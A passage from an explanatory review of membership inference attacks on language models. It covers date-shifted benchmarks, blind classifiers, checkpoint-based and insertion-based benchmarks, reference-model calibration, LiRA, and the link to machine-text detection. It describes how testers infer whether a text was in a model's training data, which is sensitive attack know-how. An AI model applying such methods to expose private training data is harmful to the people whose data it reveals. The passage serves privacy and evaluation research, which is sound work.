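where τ is the training effect. If τ is 0.02 and δ is 0.3, plain loss has a gap of 0.32. An estimate that captures nine-tenths of the extra difficulty reduces the gap to 0.05.

Unfamiliar names, numbers and foreign words raise both a model's loss and a text's compressed size, so the zlib ratio cancels some of the shift. Neighbours also cancel some of it, because they keep nearly all of the original's names and facts. But calibration also narrows the spread of the scores, and the AUC falls only if the gap between the groups shrinks by more than the spread does. This may be why the zlib ratio did slightly better than plain loss on the original WikiMIA articles. A calibrated score that does much worse than plain loss therefore suggests a distribution shift, but the groups can differ even when it doesn't do worse.

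The reference-model score rose more than any other, to 0.796. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the reference model, StableLM, had trained on more recent data than Pythia, including a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. StableLM's loss on the new articles would then rise less than Pythia's. StableLM's loss might even be lower on the new articles than on the old ones. If it were 0.09 nats lower, α would be −0.3 and the gap would grow from 0.32 to 0.41.

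This would also explain why the reference score depended so much on the size of the target model. A small Pythia model is worse than StableLM at predicting both old and new articles. A larger one can match StableLM on subjects from before 2020, but not on later ones. Much of the attack's high AUC of 0.796 probably reflects the difference between the dates at which the two models' training data ended.

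Even a short time gap can matter. Duan and colleagues also compared arXiv papers from the Pile, all posted before July 2020, with papers from later months. They report an AUC of 0.723 for non-members from August 2020 and 0.795 for non-members from June 2023. The first figure is already high because the members span many earlier years, so most are much more than a month older than the non-members. They also downloaded the new papers through a different service from the one the Pile's creators had used, so small formatting differences could have contributed.

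The overlap in seven-word sequences fell from 39.3% for papers in the Pile's held-out set to 22.7% for papers from August 2020, and then only to 20.5% for those from June 2023. Overlap therefore cannot explain much of the later rise in AUC, and new research topics, terms and references are more likely causes.

### False accusations

A cut-off chosen on date-shifted data can produce many more false positives than intended on unseen text from the same period as the members. Duan and colleagues set a cut-off for each score that flagged 1% of the new Wikipedia articles, then applied it to unseen articles from the members' period. Plain loss flagged 9.8% of them, the zlib ratio 7.9% and the reference-model score 7.5%. With cut-offs that flagged 10% of the new articles, the rates were 30.0%, 22.8% and 34.1%, in the same order.

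Splitting by date affects one of the best-known claims made with such tests. Shi and colleagues tested whether OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on copyrighted books from Books3, a collection that is part of the Pile. To choose a cut-off, they took passages from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and from 50 books first published in 2023. Their own score, Min-K%, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for plain loss, 0.81 for the zlib ratio and 0.75 for neighbour comparison. They then applied the Min-K% cut-off to 100 other books from Books3, and it flagged more than half the passages in nearly 90 of them.

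All the books in Books3 are older than the 2023 books that served as non-members. A rule that flagged every book published before 2023 would have separated the first two groups perfectly and flagged all 100 of the others. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-3 on them, but this experiment cannot establish that. The researchers would also have needed to test how many passages the cut-off flagged in older books that were definitely not in the training data.

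### Classifiers that never use the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well someone could do on such benchmarks without using the target model. Their simplest method for WikiMIA searches an article for dates and calls it a member if the latest one is before 2023. This caught 52.3% of the members at an FPR of 5%, while the best published attack with access to a model had caught 43.2%.

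A blind classifier that learns which words are typical of each group did much better. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the WikiMIA articles and tested it on the rest. It identified 94.7% of the members at the same FPR. For some other benchmarks, they searched for short phrases or strings of characters that were much more common in members. The table compares their best blind method with the best attack they found in earlier papers.

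| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (the books used to choose the cut-off for GPT-3) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Date-shifted Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Date-shifted arXiv, August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February 2023 against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
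| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Members and non-members can differ even when their publication dates fall in the same period. A benchmark built from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. The members had entered the library before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. In the meantime, the library had changed its standard preface, so that links ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The blind method used such differences to identify 55.1% of the members. When Das and colleagues removed the formatting and used only the text of the books, it still identified 16.6%.

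On BookMIA, the classifier could have learned the names of characters that appear in several passages of one book. The researchers therefore repeated the test after splitting the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, which is still far above chance.

Shortening the time between the groups helps but leaves few texts to test. The comparison of arXiv papers from February and March 2023 is the least affected by shift, and both kinds of method did only slightly better than guessing on it. Even so, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month.

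Das and colleagues conclude that results on these benchmarks do not show whether a model leaks membership. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the word classifier learned from labelled examples of the groups it had to separate, whereas a loss threshold ranks texts without labels. The classifier's higher score does not prove that the attacks rely on dates and topics. An attack might detect some real traces of training and also benefit from the shift, but the benchmark cannot show how much each contributes. Rankings have the same problem, because an attack that beats another on WikiMIA may just be better at recognising old articles.

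The flaw also affects studies that use membership tests as a tool. For example, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested whether watermarking a model's output makes its training data harder to detect, partly using benchmarks with a clear shift.

As a remedy, Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models trained on random samples. Besides the Pile, they suggest DataComp-LM. This project drew smaller pools at random from 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on them. Text outside a model's pool can serve as non-members. Because the developers usually filtered a pool for quality before training, a tester has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

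### Date-split benchmarks in 2026

Papers that propose new detection methods still use date-split benchmarks, often as their main evidence. Three papers from 2026 also ran some of the standard baselines. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim) scores a text by how far each token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues) adjusts the loss for the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* describes an attack that trains the target model further and measures how well it then reconstructs a text. The table gives the baselines' AUCs on the unparaphrased texts.

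| Paper | Benchmark | Model | Loss | zlib ratio | Neighbours | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Kim | WikiMIA, 128 words | Pythia 6.9B | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.675 | – |
| Kwak and Kim | MIMIR, Wikipedia | Pythia 6.9B | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.532 | – |
| Ke and colleagues | WikiMIA | Average of five | 0.645 | 0.661 | – | 0.638 |
| Ke and colleagues | StackMIAsub | Average of five | 0.589 | 0.558 | – | 0.554 |
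| *Active Reconstruction* | BookMIA | Llama 2 7B | 0.606 | 0.504 | – | – |
| *Active Reconstruction* | WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Qwen2 7B | 0.457 | 0.445 | – | – |
| *Active Reconstruction* | Dolma 3 arXiv | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.711 | 0.423 | – | – |

The first two rows use the same model and the same kind of text. On WikiMIA, which splits Wikipedia articles by date, all three baselines scored between 0.65 and 0.68. On MIMIR, which uses the Pile's own held-out texts, they scored about 0.53. Kwak and Kim's new score also fell, from 0.715 to 0.567. It beat the baselines on both benchmarks, so it may be a real improvement, but only the lower figure is a reasonable estimate of how well it detects training data.

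Ke and colleagues say that MIMIR reduces differences in date and source, but they report their MIMIR results in an appendix. Their main tables use WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, which splits posts from the Stack Exchange websites by date. On WikiMIA, at an FPR of 5%, plain loss caught 12.2% of the members, the reference-model score 8.5%, the zlib ratio 18.2% and the new method 22.0%. All of these rates are far below the 94.7% of a blind classifier that uses only words. The increase from 18.2% to 22.0% could come from better detection of training data or of old articles.

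The zlib ratio is especially unpredictable on these benchmarks. In a test on arXiv papers from Dolma 3, the training corpus of the Olmo 3 models, the non-members had later dates than the members. Plain loss had an AUC of 0.711, but the zlib ratio had 0.423, so it tended to rank non-members as more member-like than members. The ratio's bias towards long texts could cause this if the non-members were longer on average. The test allowed up to 2,048 tokens per text, so lengths could vary widely.

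Length may also explain why papers disagree about how much paraphrasing weakens the zlib ratio. Ke and colleagues found that paraphrasing the WikiMIA articles lowered the ratio's average AUC from 0.661 to 0.604, and Shi and colleagues found a similar fall. In Kwak and Kim's tests with 128-word texts, the AUC fell only from 0.686 to 0.685. The AUC of plain loss barely changed in any of the three papers. A paraphrase can be longer or shorter than its original, which affects total compressed size much more than average loss, so the result may depend on how each paper prepared its paraphrases.

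WikiMIA 2024 Hard reduces the shift by pairing older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia article. Both baselines scored below 0.5 on it. Both groups cover the same subjects, so the model no longer has the advantage of knowing old events better than new ones. But later versions have been edited more, and if this made them easier to predict, it would lower the AUC of any test based on loss.

### Before and after a checkpoint

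The order in which a model trains on its data can provide a random split without a held-out set. Developers usually shuffle the data before training and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. For any checkpoint from the first pass through the data, the texts the model has already trained on are members and the rest are non-members. The shuffle assigns membership at random, as the coin flip does in the membership game. Developers also filter and deduplicate all the texts together, so the split avoids the problem with MIMIR's filter, which applied only to non-members.

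Wang and colleagues used this method to build CheckMIABench. For the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, they chose the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass. They drew members from the steps before it and non-members from the next 1,500 steps. To check the split, they trained several kinds of blind classifier on 4,000 texts from each group and tested them on 1,000 others from each. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, with a standard error of 0.013.

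The table gives the results for plain loss and the zlib ratio, also on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Model | Loss: AUC | zlib ratio: AUC | Loss: TPR at 1% FPR | zlib ratio: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.513 | 0.499 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.513 | 0.499 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.512 | 0.499 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
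| Pythia 2.8B | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.505 | 0.499 | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Neither these AUCs nor those of the four other attacks in the study are significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues did not test neighbour comparison or a separate reference model.

The zlib ratio identified 1.6% of members on every Pythia model, slightly more than the 1% expected from guessing. If the excess came from training, it should have grown with model size. The constant rate suggests that the sample happens to contain a few more members than non-members with very low ratios, whichever model computes the loss.

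CheckMIABench is too small to rule out a weak effect. Banaei and colleagues found an AUC of 0.519 for documents inserted once, which would be only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5 on this benchmark. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would require about 6,700 texts in each group. The model also trained on most of the members many thousands of steps before the checkpoint, so it may have forgotten them.

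The method works only if the developers publish the training data, its exact order and the checkpoints, as those of Pythia and OLMo did and those of Llama and Qwen did not. The method also cannot show how detection depends on repetition, because nobody controlled how often each text occurred.

### Random insertion of up to 256 copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to control how many times each text appeared in the training data. They randomly assigned each book passage, biography, test question or other text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts with 0 copies are the non-members. The researchers also searched the rest of the training data for the inserted texts and removed 7,540 matching documents, so the counts should be close to exact. Together, the inserted copies made up 0.016% of the larger training set, which had 500 billion tokens.

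The researchers ran plain loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and a variant of Min-K%, but no reference-model or neighbour attack. The table shows AUCs by number of copies inserted, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages come from rarely downloaded Project Gutenberg books, the biographies are synthetic, and the exam questions come from MMLU, a common benchmark. For the control in the last row, the researchers trained the same kind of model without any insertions and tested it on the same groups of passages.

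| Texts, test and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, loss, 8B | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Book passages, zlib ratio, 8B | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, loss, 8B | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, zlib ratio, 8B | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exam questions, loss, 8B | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
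| Exam questions, zlib ratio, 8B | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Book passages, loss, 1B | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Book passages, loss, 8B without insertions | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |

Texts with one copy were barely detectable, while those with 64 copies were almost perfectly detectable on the larger model. Book passages needed about four times as many copies on the smaller model to reach a similar AUC (0.730 with 64 copies, compared with 0.732 with 16 on the larger model).

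Plain loss had an AUC of 0.539 for the one-copy group, but it also had an AUC of 0.522 for that group on a control model that had trained on none of the passages. The group must by chance have contained slightly easier passages. This difference, rather than training, explains more than half of the margin over 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

A rough calculation can remove these differences. For the book passages, the normal-distribution formula converts each AUC for plain loss into a gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations. Subtracting the control model's gap leaves about 0.06 for one copy, 0.25 for 4 copies, 0.9 for 16 and 3.6 for 64. The effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, as it did when Banaei and colleagues inserted papers repeatedly. The figure for one copy is close to the 6% estimated from plain loss on the Pile's Wikipedia articles,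 though both are imprecise.

At 0.06 standard deviations per copy, plain loss would need about 30 copies to reach an AUC of 0.9. A strict cut-off requires more copies. If the scores followed normal distributions, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations would give a TPR of only 8% at an FPR of 1%, and a gap of 3.6 standard deviations would give about 90%.

The zlib ratio never beat plain loss on the 8B model. It did worst on exam questions, where its AUC with 16 copies was 0.775, compared with 0.857 for plain loss. Exam questions vary greatly in length, and the zlib ratio favours long texts. On the biographies, which all follow the same template, the difference was smaller.

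These copy counts apply to one size of training set. When Wei and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 500 billion, the models more strongly memorised texts that appeared the same number of times. Commercial models train on many trillions of tokens, which should reduce the effect of each copy, but they are also much larger, which should increase it.

The timing of the copies matters too. In further runs with a 1B model and 100 billion tokens, the researchers inserted all the copies during a single quarter of training. The final model showed no memorization of texts inserted in the first quarter, even those with 256 copies. Inserting the copies in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run.

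Even when texts are assigned at random, training on one group can affect the model's results on the other. In one set of test questions, many began with the same sentence, and some of these were inserted into the training data while others were held out. The models trained with insertions answered more than half of the held-out questions correctly, while the standard model answered almost none. The researchers concluded that they could not use this set to study the effect of the number of copies. In a membership test, such non-members would have a low loss because of their near-copies in the training data, and the AUC would understate how much the model had memorised.

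## Reference models, from one borrowed model to 128 trained ones

When members and non-members came from the same distribution, compressed size and neighbours hardly improved on plain loss for texts a model had trained on once. Either these baselines estimate a text's difficulty badly, or training leaves so little trace that even a good estimate would not help much. Reference models can help show which explanation is right, because a tester with enough computing power can use them to estimate difficulty very accurately.

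### What a good reference needs

A good reference model was trained on text from the same distribution as the target's training data, but not on the text being tested. Duan and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to find because developers' collections of web text overlap.

How much the overlap matters depends on which texts it covers. Suppose the reference trained on a share q₁ of the members and a share q₀ of the non-members, and that this lowered its loss on each of them by τ_ref. The gap between the two groups' average scores is then

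τ − (q₁ − q₀)·τ_ref,

where τ is the training effect in the target. If the reference's developers collected members and non-members equally often, the shares cancel and the average gap is still τ, although the scores become noisier. If the reference trained on the target's own corpus, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0. The gap is then τ − τ_ref, which is positive only if the target memorised the members better than the reference did.

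Watson and colleagues, whose method Duan and colleagues followed, avoided the overlap by splitting each dataset. They trained the target on one part and a reference with the same design and settings on another. Their calibrated score subtracts the average result of one or more references from the target's result, though most of their experiments used just one reference. On a dataset of German credit records, one reference raised the AUC of the loss test from 0.542 to 0.648. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 images, going from one reference to ten added as much as 0.05.

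They also tried a reference that takes less compute to make, for testers who have the target's weights. They continued training the target on other data from the same distribution, so that it partly forgot its original training set, and used the result as the reference. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.731 for a reference trained from scratch and 0.676 for the loss alone.

On CIFAR-10, calibration raised the AUC but lowered the share of correct decisions from 71.2% to 65.7%. One explanation, from *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), is that subtracting the reference loss makes some non-members with medium or high loss look like members, although plain loss would have classified them correctly. For example, a text with a loss of 4.0 under the target and 4.3 under the reference gets a score of −0.3. With a single reference, the tester cannot tell whether a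 difference of 0.3 is unusual for that text or whether any two models would differ by as much.

### Eight borrowed references for Pythia

Training a reference for a large language model is expensive, so most testers borrow an existing model. Duan and colleagues tried eight as references. The table shows the AUCs on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model for four of the domains tested.

| Reference | Its training data | Wikipedia | Pile CC | ArXiv | HackerNews |
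|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | – | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.518 |
| DistilGPT2, 82M | Learned from GPT-2 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| GPT-2, 124M | Web pages | 0.514 | 0.548 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| OPT, 1.3B | Parts of the Pile and other text | 0.522 | 0.555 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | The Pile | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.559 |
| SILO, 1.4B | Openly licensed text, including HackerNews | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.453 |
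| LLaMA, 7B | Trillions of tokens, mostly web text | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| StableLM, 3B | Over a trillion tokens, including parts of the Pile | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | The Pile | 0.517 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.561 |

StableLM was the best reference model on Wikipedia, Pile CC and HackerNews. On Wikipedia, the two GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia model were no more useful than having no reference model.

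A reference model that has memorised the members better than the target has can push the AUC below 0.5, as SILO did on HackerNews. SILO was trained for several epochs on a corpus that included HackerNews, so τ_ref was probably larger than τ and the gap negative. When the target was a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters, which should memorise less, the AUC fell to 0.398, almost eight standard errors below 0.5.

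The smaller Pythia model had trained on the same texts as the targets, so an attack using it as the reference could detect only what a target had memorised more strongly than the smaller model had. On ArXiv, the attack's AUC was 0.472 against the 160-million-parameter target, 0.528 against the 2.8-billion-parameter one and 0.581 against the largest. The extraction study's comparison of large and small GPT-2 models relied on the same difference in memorisation.

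Averaging the scores from all the references did not help either. Duan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a text has a total loss of 660 nats under both the target and the reference, but the target splits it into 220 tokens and the reference into 200. The losses per token are 3.0 and 3.3, so the score is −0.3 even though the two models predict the text equally well. This gap is more than ten times the effect of training on a text once. Dividing both totals by the number of bytes in the text would avoid the problem.

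A reference model that works for one target model can fail for another. Duan and colleagues used StableLM again as the reference when testing the one-billion-parameter OLMo model. On Reddit posts, where the members seem to have been harder texts, it raised the AUC from 0.464 to 0.495, as a good correction for difficulty should. But on Common Crawl pages it lowered the AUC from 0.509 to 0.412, and from 0.498 to 0.410 on the larger OLMo model.

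A result this far below 0.5 suggests that the groups contained different kinds of text, or that StableLM had trained on more of the members than of the non-members. Duan and colleagues do not determine the cause. A tester with only the OLMo model and a list of suspect pages could not have known that StableLM was an unsuitable reference, because choosing a suitable one requires texts whose membership is already known.

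### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) in their study of image classifiers. It replaces the borrowed reference model with many models trained for the purpose. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied LiRA to language models in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of their paper on strong attacks.

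1. Collect a pool of texts twice the size of the target's training set. The target itself trains on a random half of this pool.
2. Train many reference models with the target's design and settings, each on its own random half of the pool. With 128 references, about 64 train on any given text and about 64 do not.
3. For each text, measure the loss under every reference. Fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on the text, p_in, and another to the losses of those that did not, p_out.
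4. Measure the target's loss on the text and compute the ratio

Λ(x) = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x)).

5. Call the text a member if the ratio is above a cut-off, which the tester sets on known non-members to get the desired FPR.

The next table works through two invented texts. For simplicity, both distributions for a text have the same standard deviation.

| | Page of an obscure novel | Program with a standard licence |
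|---|---|---|
| Average loss, models without the text | 3.30 | 0.400 |
| Average loss, models with the text | 3.26 | 0.396 |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Target's loss | 3.25 | 0.399 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The novel is more likely than the program to be in the training set, even though the target's loss on the novel is eight times as high. If each text had a 50% chance of being in the training set beforehand, the ratios would raise the novel's chance to 62% and lower the program's to 44%.

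The average loss on a text across the models trained without it directly estimates the text's difficulty, D(x). With 64 such models, the standard error of this average is one-eighth of the standard deviation between models. The zlib ratio estimates difficulty indirectly, from repetition and character frequencies, and neighbour comparison estimates it from other texts that may be easier or harder. LiRA uses the loss on the text itself, under models that differ from the target only in their random selection of training data and other randomness in training.

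LiRA also measures how much each text's loss varies between models, which is impossible with a single reference model. A loss 0.05 nats below expectation is one standard deviation below for the novel page and more than twelve for the program. Accounting for this variation should reduce the problem with high-loss non-members if their losses vary more from model to model.

This accuracy requires half of the references to train on the text under test, so a tester has to train new models to check a new text. An "offline" version of LiRA uses only models that did not train on the text and checks whether the target's loss is unusually low compared with theirs. It can reuse old models for new texts, but it does not measure how far training on the text would lower the loss.

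### How many references are enough

A simplified calculation shows why the benefit of extra references runs out. Suppose the tester subtracts the average loss of n references that did not train on the text, and let σ now stand only for the variation between training runs. The reference average adds noise with variance σ²/n to the target's own σ², so

AUC = Φ(τ / (σ√(2(1 + 1/n)))).

If τ is 0.65σ, the AUC is 0.63 with one reference and 0.67 with ten. No number of references can raise it above 0.68, because the remaining errors come from the target's own training run.

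Hayes and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with LiRA, but it took more models to reach. On a target with 140 million parameters, the AUC was about 0.56 with one reference model of each kind, 0.63 with eight of each and 0.678 with 64 of each. Going from 128 of each to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

LiRA does poorly with few reference models because it has to estimate both distributions. With only one model trained on the text and one not, the trained one can by chance have the higher loss, and LiRA then counts a low loss in the target model as evidence against membership. If τ is 0.65σ, this happens for about a third of texts.

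When compute is limited, Hayes and colleagues suggest RMIA, another reference-model attack. It divides the target model's result on a text by the reference models' average, then checks how often this ratio exceeds the same ratio for other texts. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA with few reference models (0.643 versus 0.594) but a lower one with many (0.658 versus 0.678).

### Results for over 4,000 models

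Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. For their main experiment, they made one pass through the data and used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. The table gives LiRA's AUC with 128 reference models.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
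| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Even with a very good estimate of difficulty, the attack never reached an AUC of 0.7. By the formula AUC = Φ(τ / (σ√2)), an AUC of 0.699 corresponds to a training effect (τ) that is 74% of the variation between runs (σ), and an AUC of 0.553 to one that is 19%. On the Pile's Wikipedia articles, the training effect for plain loss was about 6% of the spread in its scores. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right. The low-compute baselines don't remove most of the variation in difficulty, and a single training pass over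 a text also has a smaller effect than the random differences between training runs.

The AUC has no clear trend with model size. With this many texts, sampling error cannot explain a drop from 0.689 to 0.547, so something about the training must differ between the sizes. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a different rule for choosing the number of training tokens might give steadier results. When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the TPR at a fixed FPR rose steadily with size.

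The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Among 140-million-parameter models trained for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. A model trained for one epoch on very few texts has probably learned little about any of them.

Repetition made a larger difference. With 44-million-parameter models, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through a dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. After one pass through the half it was 0.628, so nearly all of the increase came from training on each text again. But the TPR at strict cut-offs did not improve much. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on only 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after 13.

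The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of texts changes the model, may matter almost as much as a second pass. The attack on the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.678 after a one-epoch run, but only 0.573 after the first epoch of a ten-epoch run on a dataset of the same size. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning rate, which falls to its minimum by the end of a one-epoch run but is still high after the first epoch of a longer run. At a higher rate, later updates may overwrite more of what the model has just learned.

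### Decisions about individual texts

An attack with an AUC of nearly 0.7 can still be unreliable on individual texts. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of 16.8 million texts, and attacked each model in turn, using the others as references. On average, LiRA correctly identified a member 54.3% of the time. For many texts, its answer depended on the random seed and on which model was the target, and was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

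Training texts were easier to detect when they came late in the training run, were long, or contained unusual words. Length probably helps because random differences between models partly average out over many tokens.

The most confident decisions were more accurate, but not accurate enough to support an accusation. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter target, 713 were members. Half the texts in the pool were members, so a score this high multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5. If only 1% of the texts had been members, evidence of the same strength would have raised the probability of membership to only about 2.5%.

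Given the first 50 tokens of even the most easily extracted of these 713 members, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. LiRA can thus detect training text that the model would almost never reproduce, while the extraction study of GPT-2 dealt with passages that the model had produced word for word.

### How far the bound reaches

Hayes and colleagues regard LiRA's results as an upper bound on how well weaker attacks could do in the same setting. A new score that uses only the average loss and a rougher estimate of difficulty is unlikely to do better on these models. A reported AUC of 0.8 on text from a single training pass is therefore a reason to check for distribution shift or repeated texts. But the bound comes from experiments with one strong attack, and nobody has proved that a better attack is impossible.

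Someone who can rerun the target's own training can already do better. With a reference model made this way, Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.767 on a one-billion-parameter model, compared with LiRA's 0.553 at that size. Their target and reference differed far less than two models trained from scratch on different halves of a pool. They also inserted the documents near the end of training, which left less time for forgetting.

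The results are also hard to extend to larger models. The one-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on three trillion tokens, about 3,000 per parameter, compared with 20 in Hayes and colleagues' main experiment. Each text should be harder to detect with more data per parameter but easier with more parameters. The AUCs in the table are too irregular to extrapolate.

Testing larger models directly would take far more computation, because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, training 128 reference models for the study's largest model took about as much computation as one pass of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model through the deduplicated Pile. Running LiRA on Pythia itself would require 128 such passes. The tester would also have to know the target's design, settings and training distribution, which many developers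 keep secret.

Attacks that use more than the loss fall outside the bound. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* describes attacks that use the model's gradients, which show how to change each parameter to lower the loss on a text. The tester trains a classifier on these gradients, using a random sample of less than 0.001% of the training data as known members. SAFR AI reports that these attacks are very strong on pretrained models. But the classifier can also learn any difference in subject or format between members and non-members, so its results need the same check with a blind classifier as any other benchmark score. The method also requires the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and few outsiders have both.

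## The three scores as estimates of one likelihood ratio

The zlib ratio, the reference-model score and the neighbour score each compare the target model's loss on a text with an estimate of how hard the text is to predict. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Text Detectors Are Membership Inference Attacks* that all three approximate the same ratio, the text's probability under the target model divided by its probability as human writing. This ratio is also the best statistic for deciding whether the model wrote the text, so a membership test can wrongly flag text the model wrote as training data.

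### The theorem and its counting argument

The ratio is

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_H(x).

P_M(x) is the probability that the target model assigns to the whole text x. P_H(x) is the unknown probability that a randomly drawn piece of human writing is exactly x.

A detector of machine-written text decides whether a text came from human writing or from the model. If both distributions are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test with the same FPR catches more of the model's texts than a cut-off on Λ.

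For membership, the choice is between a random draw from the training set and a random draw from human writing at large. Suppose the training set has N texts and x occurs k times among them. A random draw from the set then produces x with probability k/N. A model with unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly would give x exactly this probability. Writing q for P_H(x),

Λ(x) = (k/N) / q = k / (Nq).

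Nq is the expected number of copies among N random pieces of human writing, so Λ is the actual number of copies divided by the expected number. In a set of a million files, a licence that makes up one in every thousand human files should occur about 1,000 times. If it occurs 1,050 times, Λ is 1.05. A court report with a q of one in a billion should occur 0.001 times, so a single copy gives a Λ of 1,000. The model's probability alone would rank the licence far above the court report. Dividing by q reverses the order, which is the intended effect of difficulty calibration.

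The assumptions are so strong that they nearly settle the question by themselves. A model that fits its training set perfectly assigns zero probability to every other text, so any text with a nonzero probability is a member, and the denominator isn't needed to identify it. Such a model could also only generate copies of its training texts. Generated texts and training texts would then have the same distribution, which is why one statistic is optimal for detecting both.

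The paper also gives a limit on how much any test can improve on the 50% accuracy of guessing. The gain is at most √(K/8), where K is the average amount by which the model's total loss on a text exceeds that of a predictor with perfect knowledge of human writing. Since no gain can exceed 0.5, the limit matters only if K is below 2 nats. For a text of 220 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token, and real models are unlikely to be so close to human writing.

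### What changes after one pass

Koike and colleagues acknowledge that language models usually get only one pass through their data, and that other statistics may then work better. One pass leaves a model far from a perfect fit. The 220-token news item in the zlib example had a total loss of 660 nats. If it occurred once among a billion training texts, a perfect fit would cut that loss to 21 nats. The effect that Banaei and colleagues measured for a single copy would lower it by only about 5 nats, less than 1% of the reduction from a perfect fit.

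For a real model, then, Λ mostly measures something other than membership. Let L_H(x) be the text's loss per token under the true distribution of human writing. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens turns a cut-off on Λ into a cut-off on

L(x) − L_H(x) = [D(x) − L_H(x)] − m·τ(x) + ε.

The bracket is the amount by which the model would mispredict the text if it had never trained on it. This might be 0.3 nats per token for a recipe and 0.9 for a page of tax law, and a training effect of 0.02 would be too small to detect against that variation. So even a tester who knew P_H exactly could still have a poor membership test.

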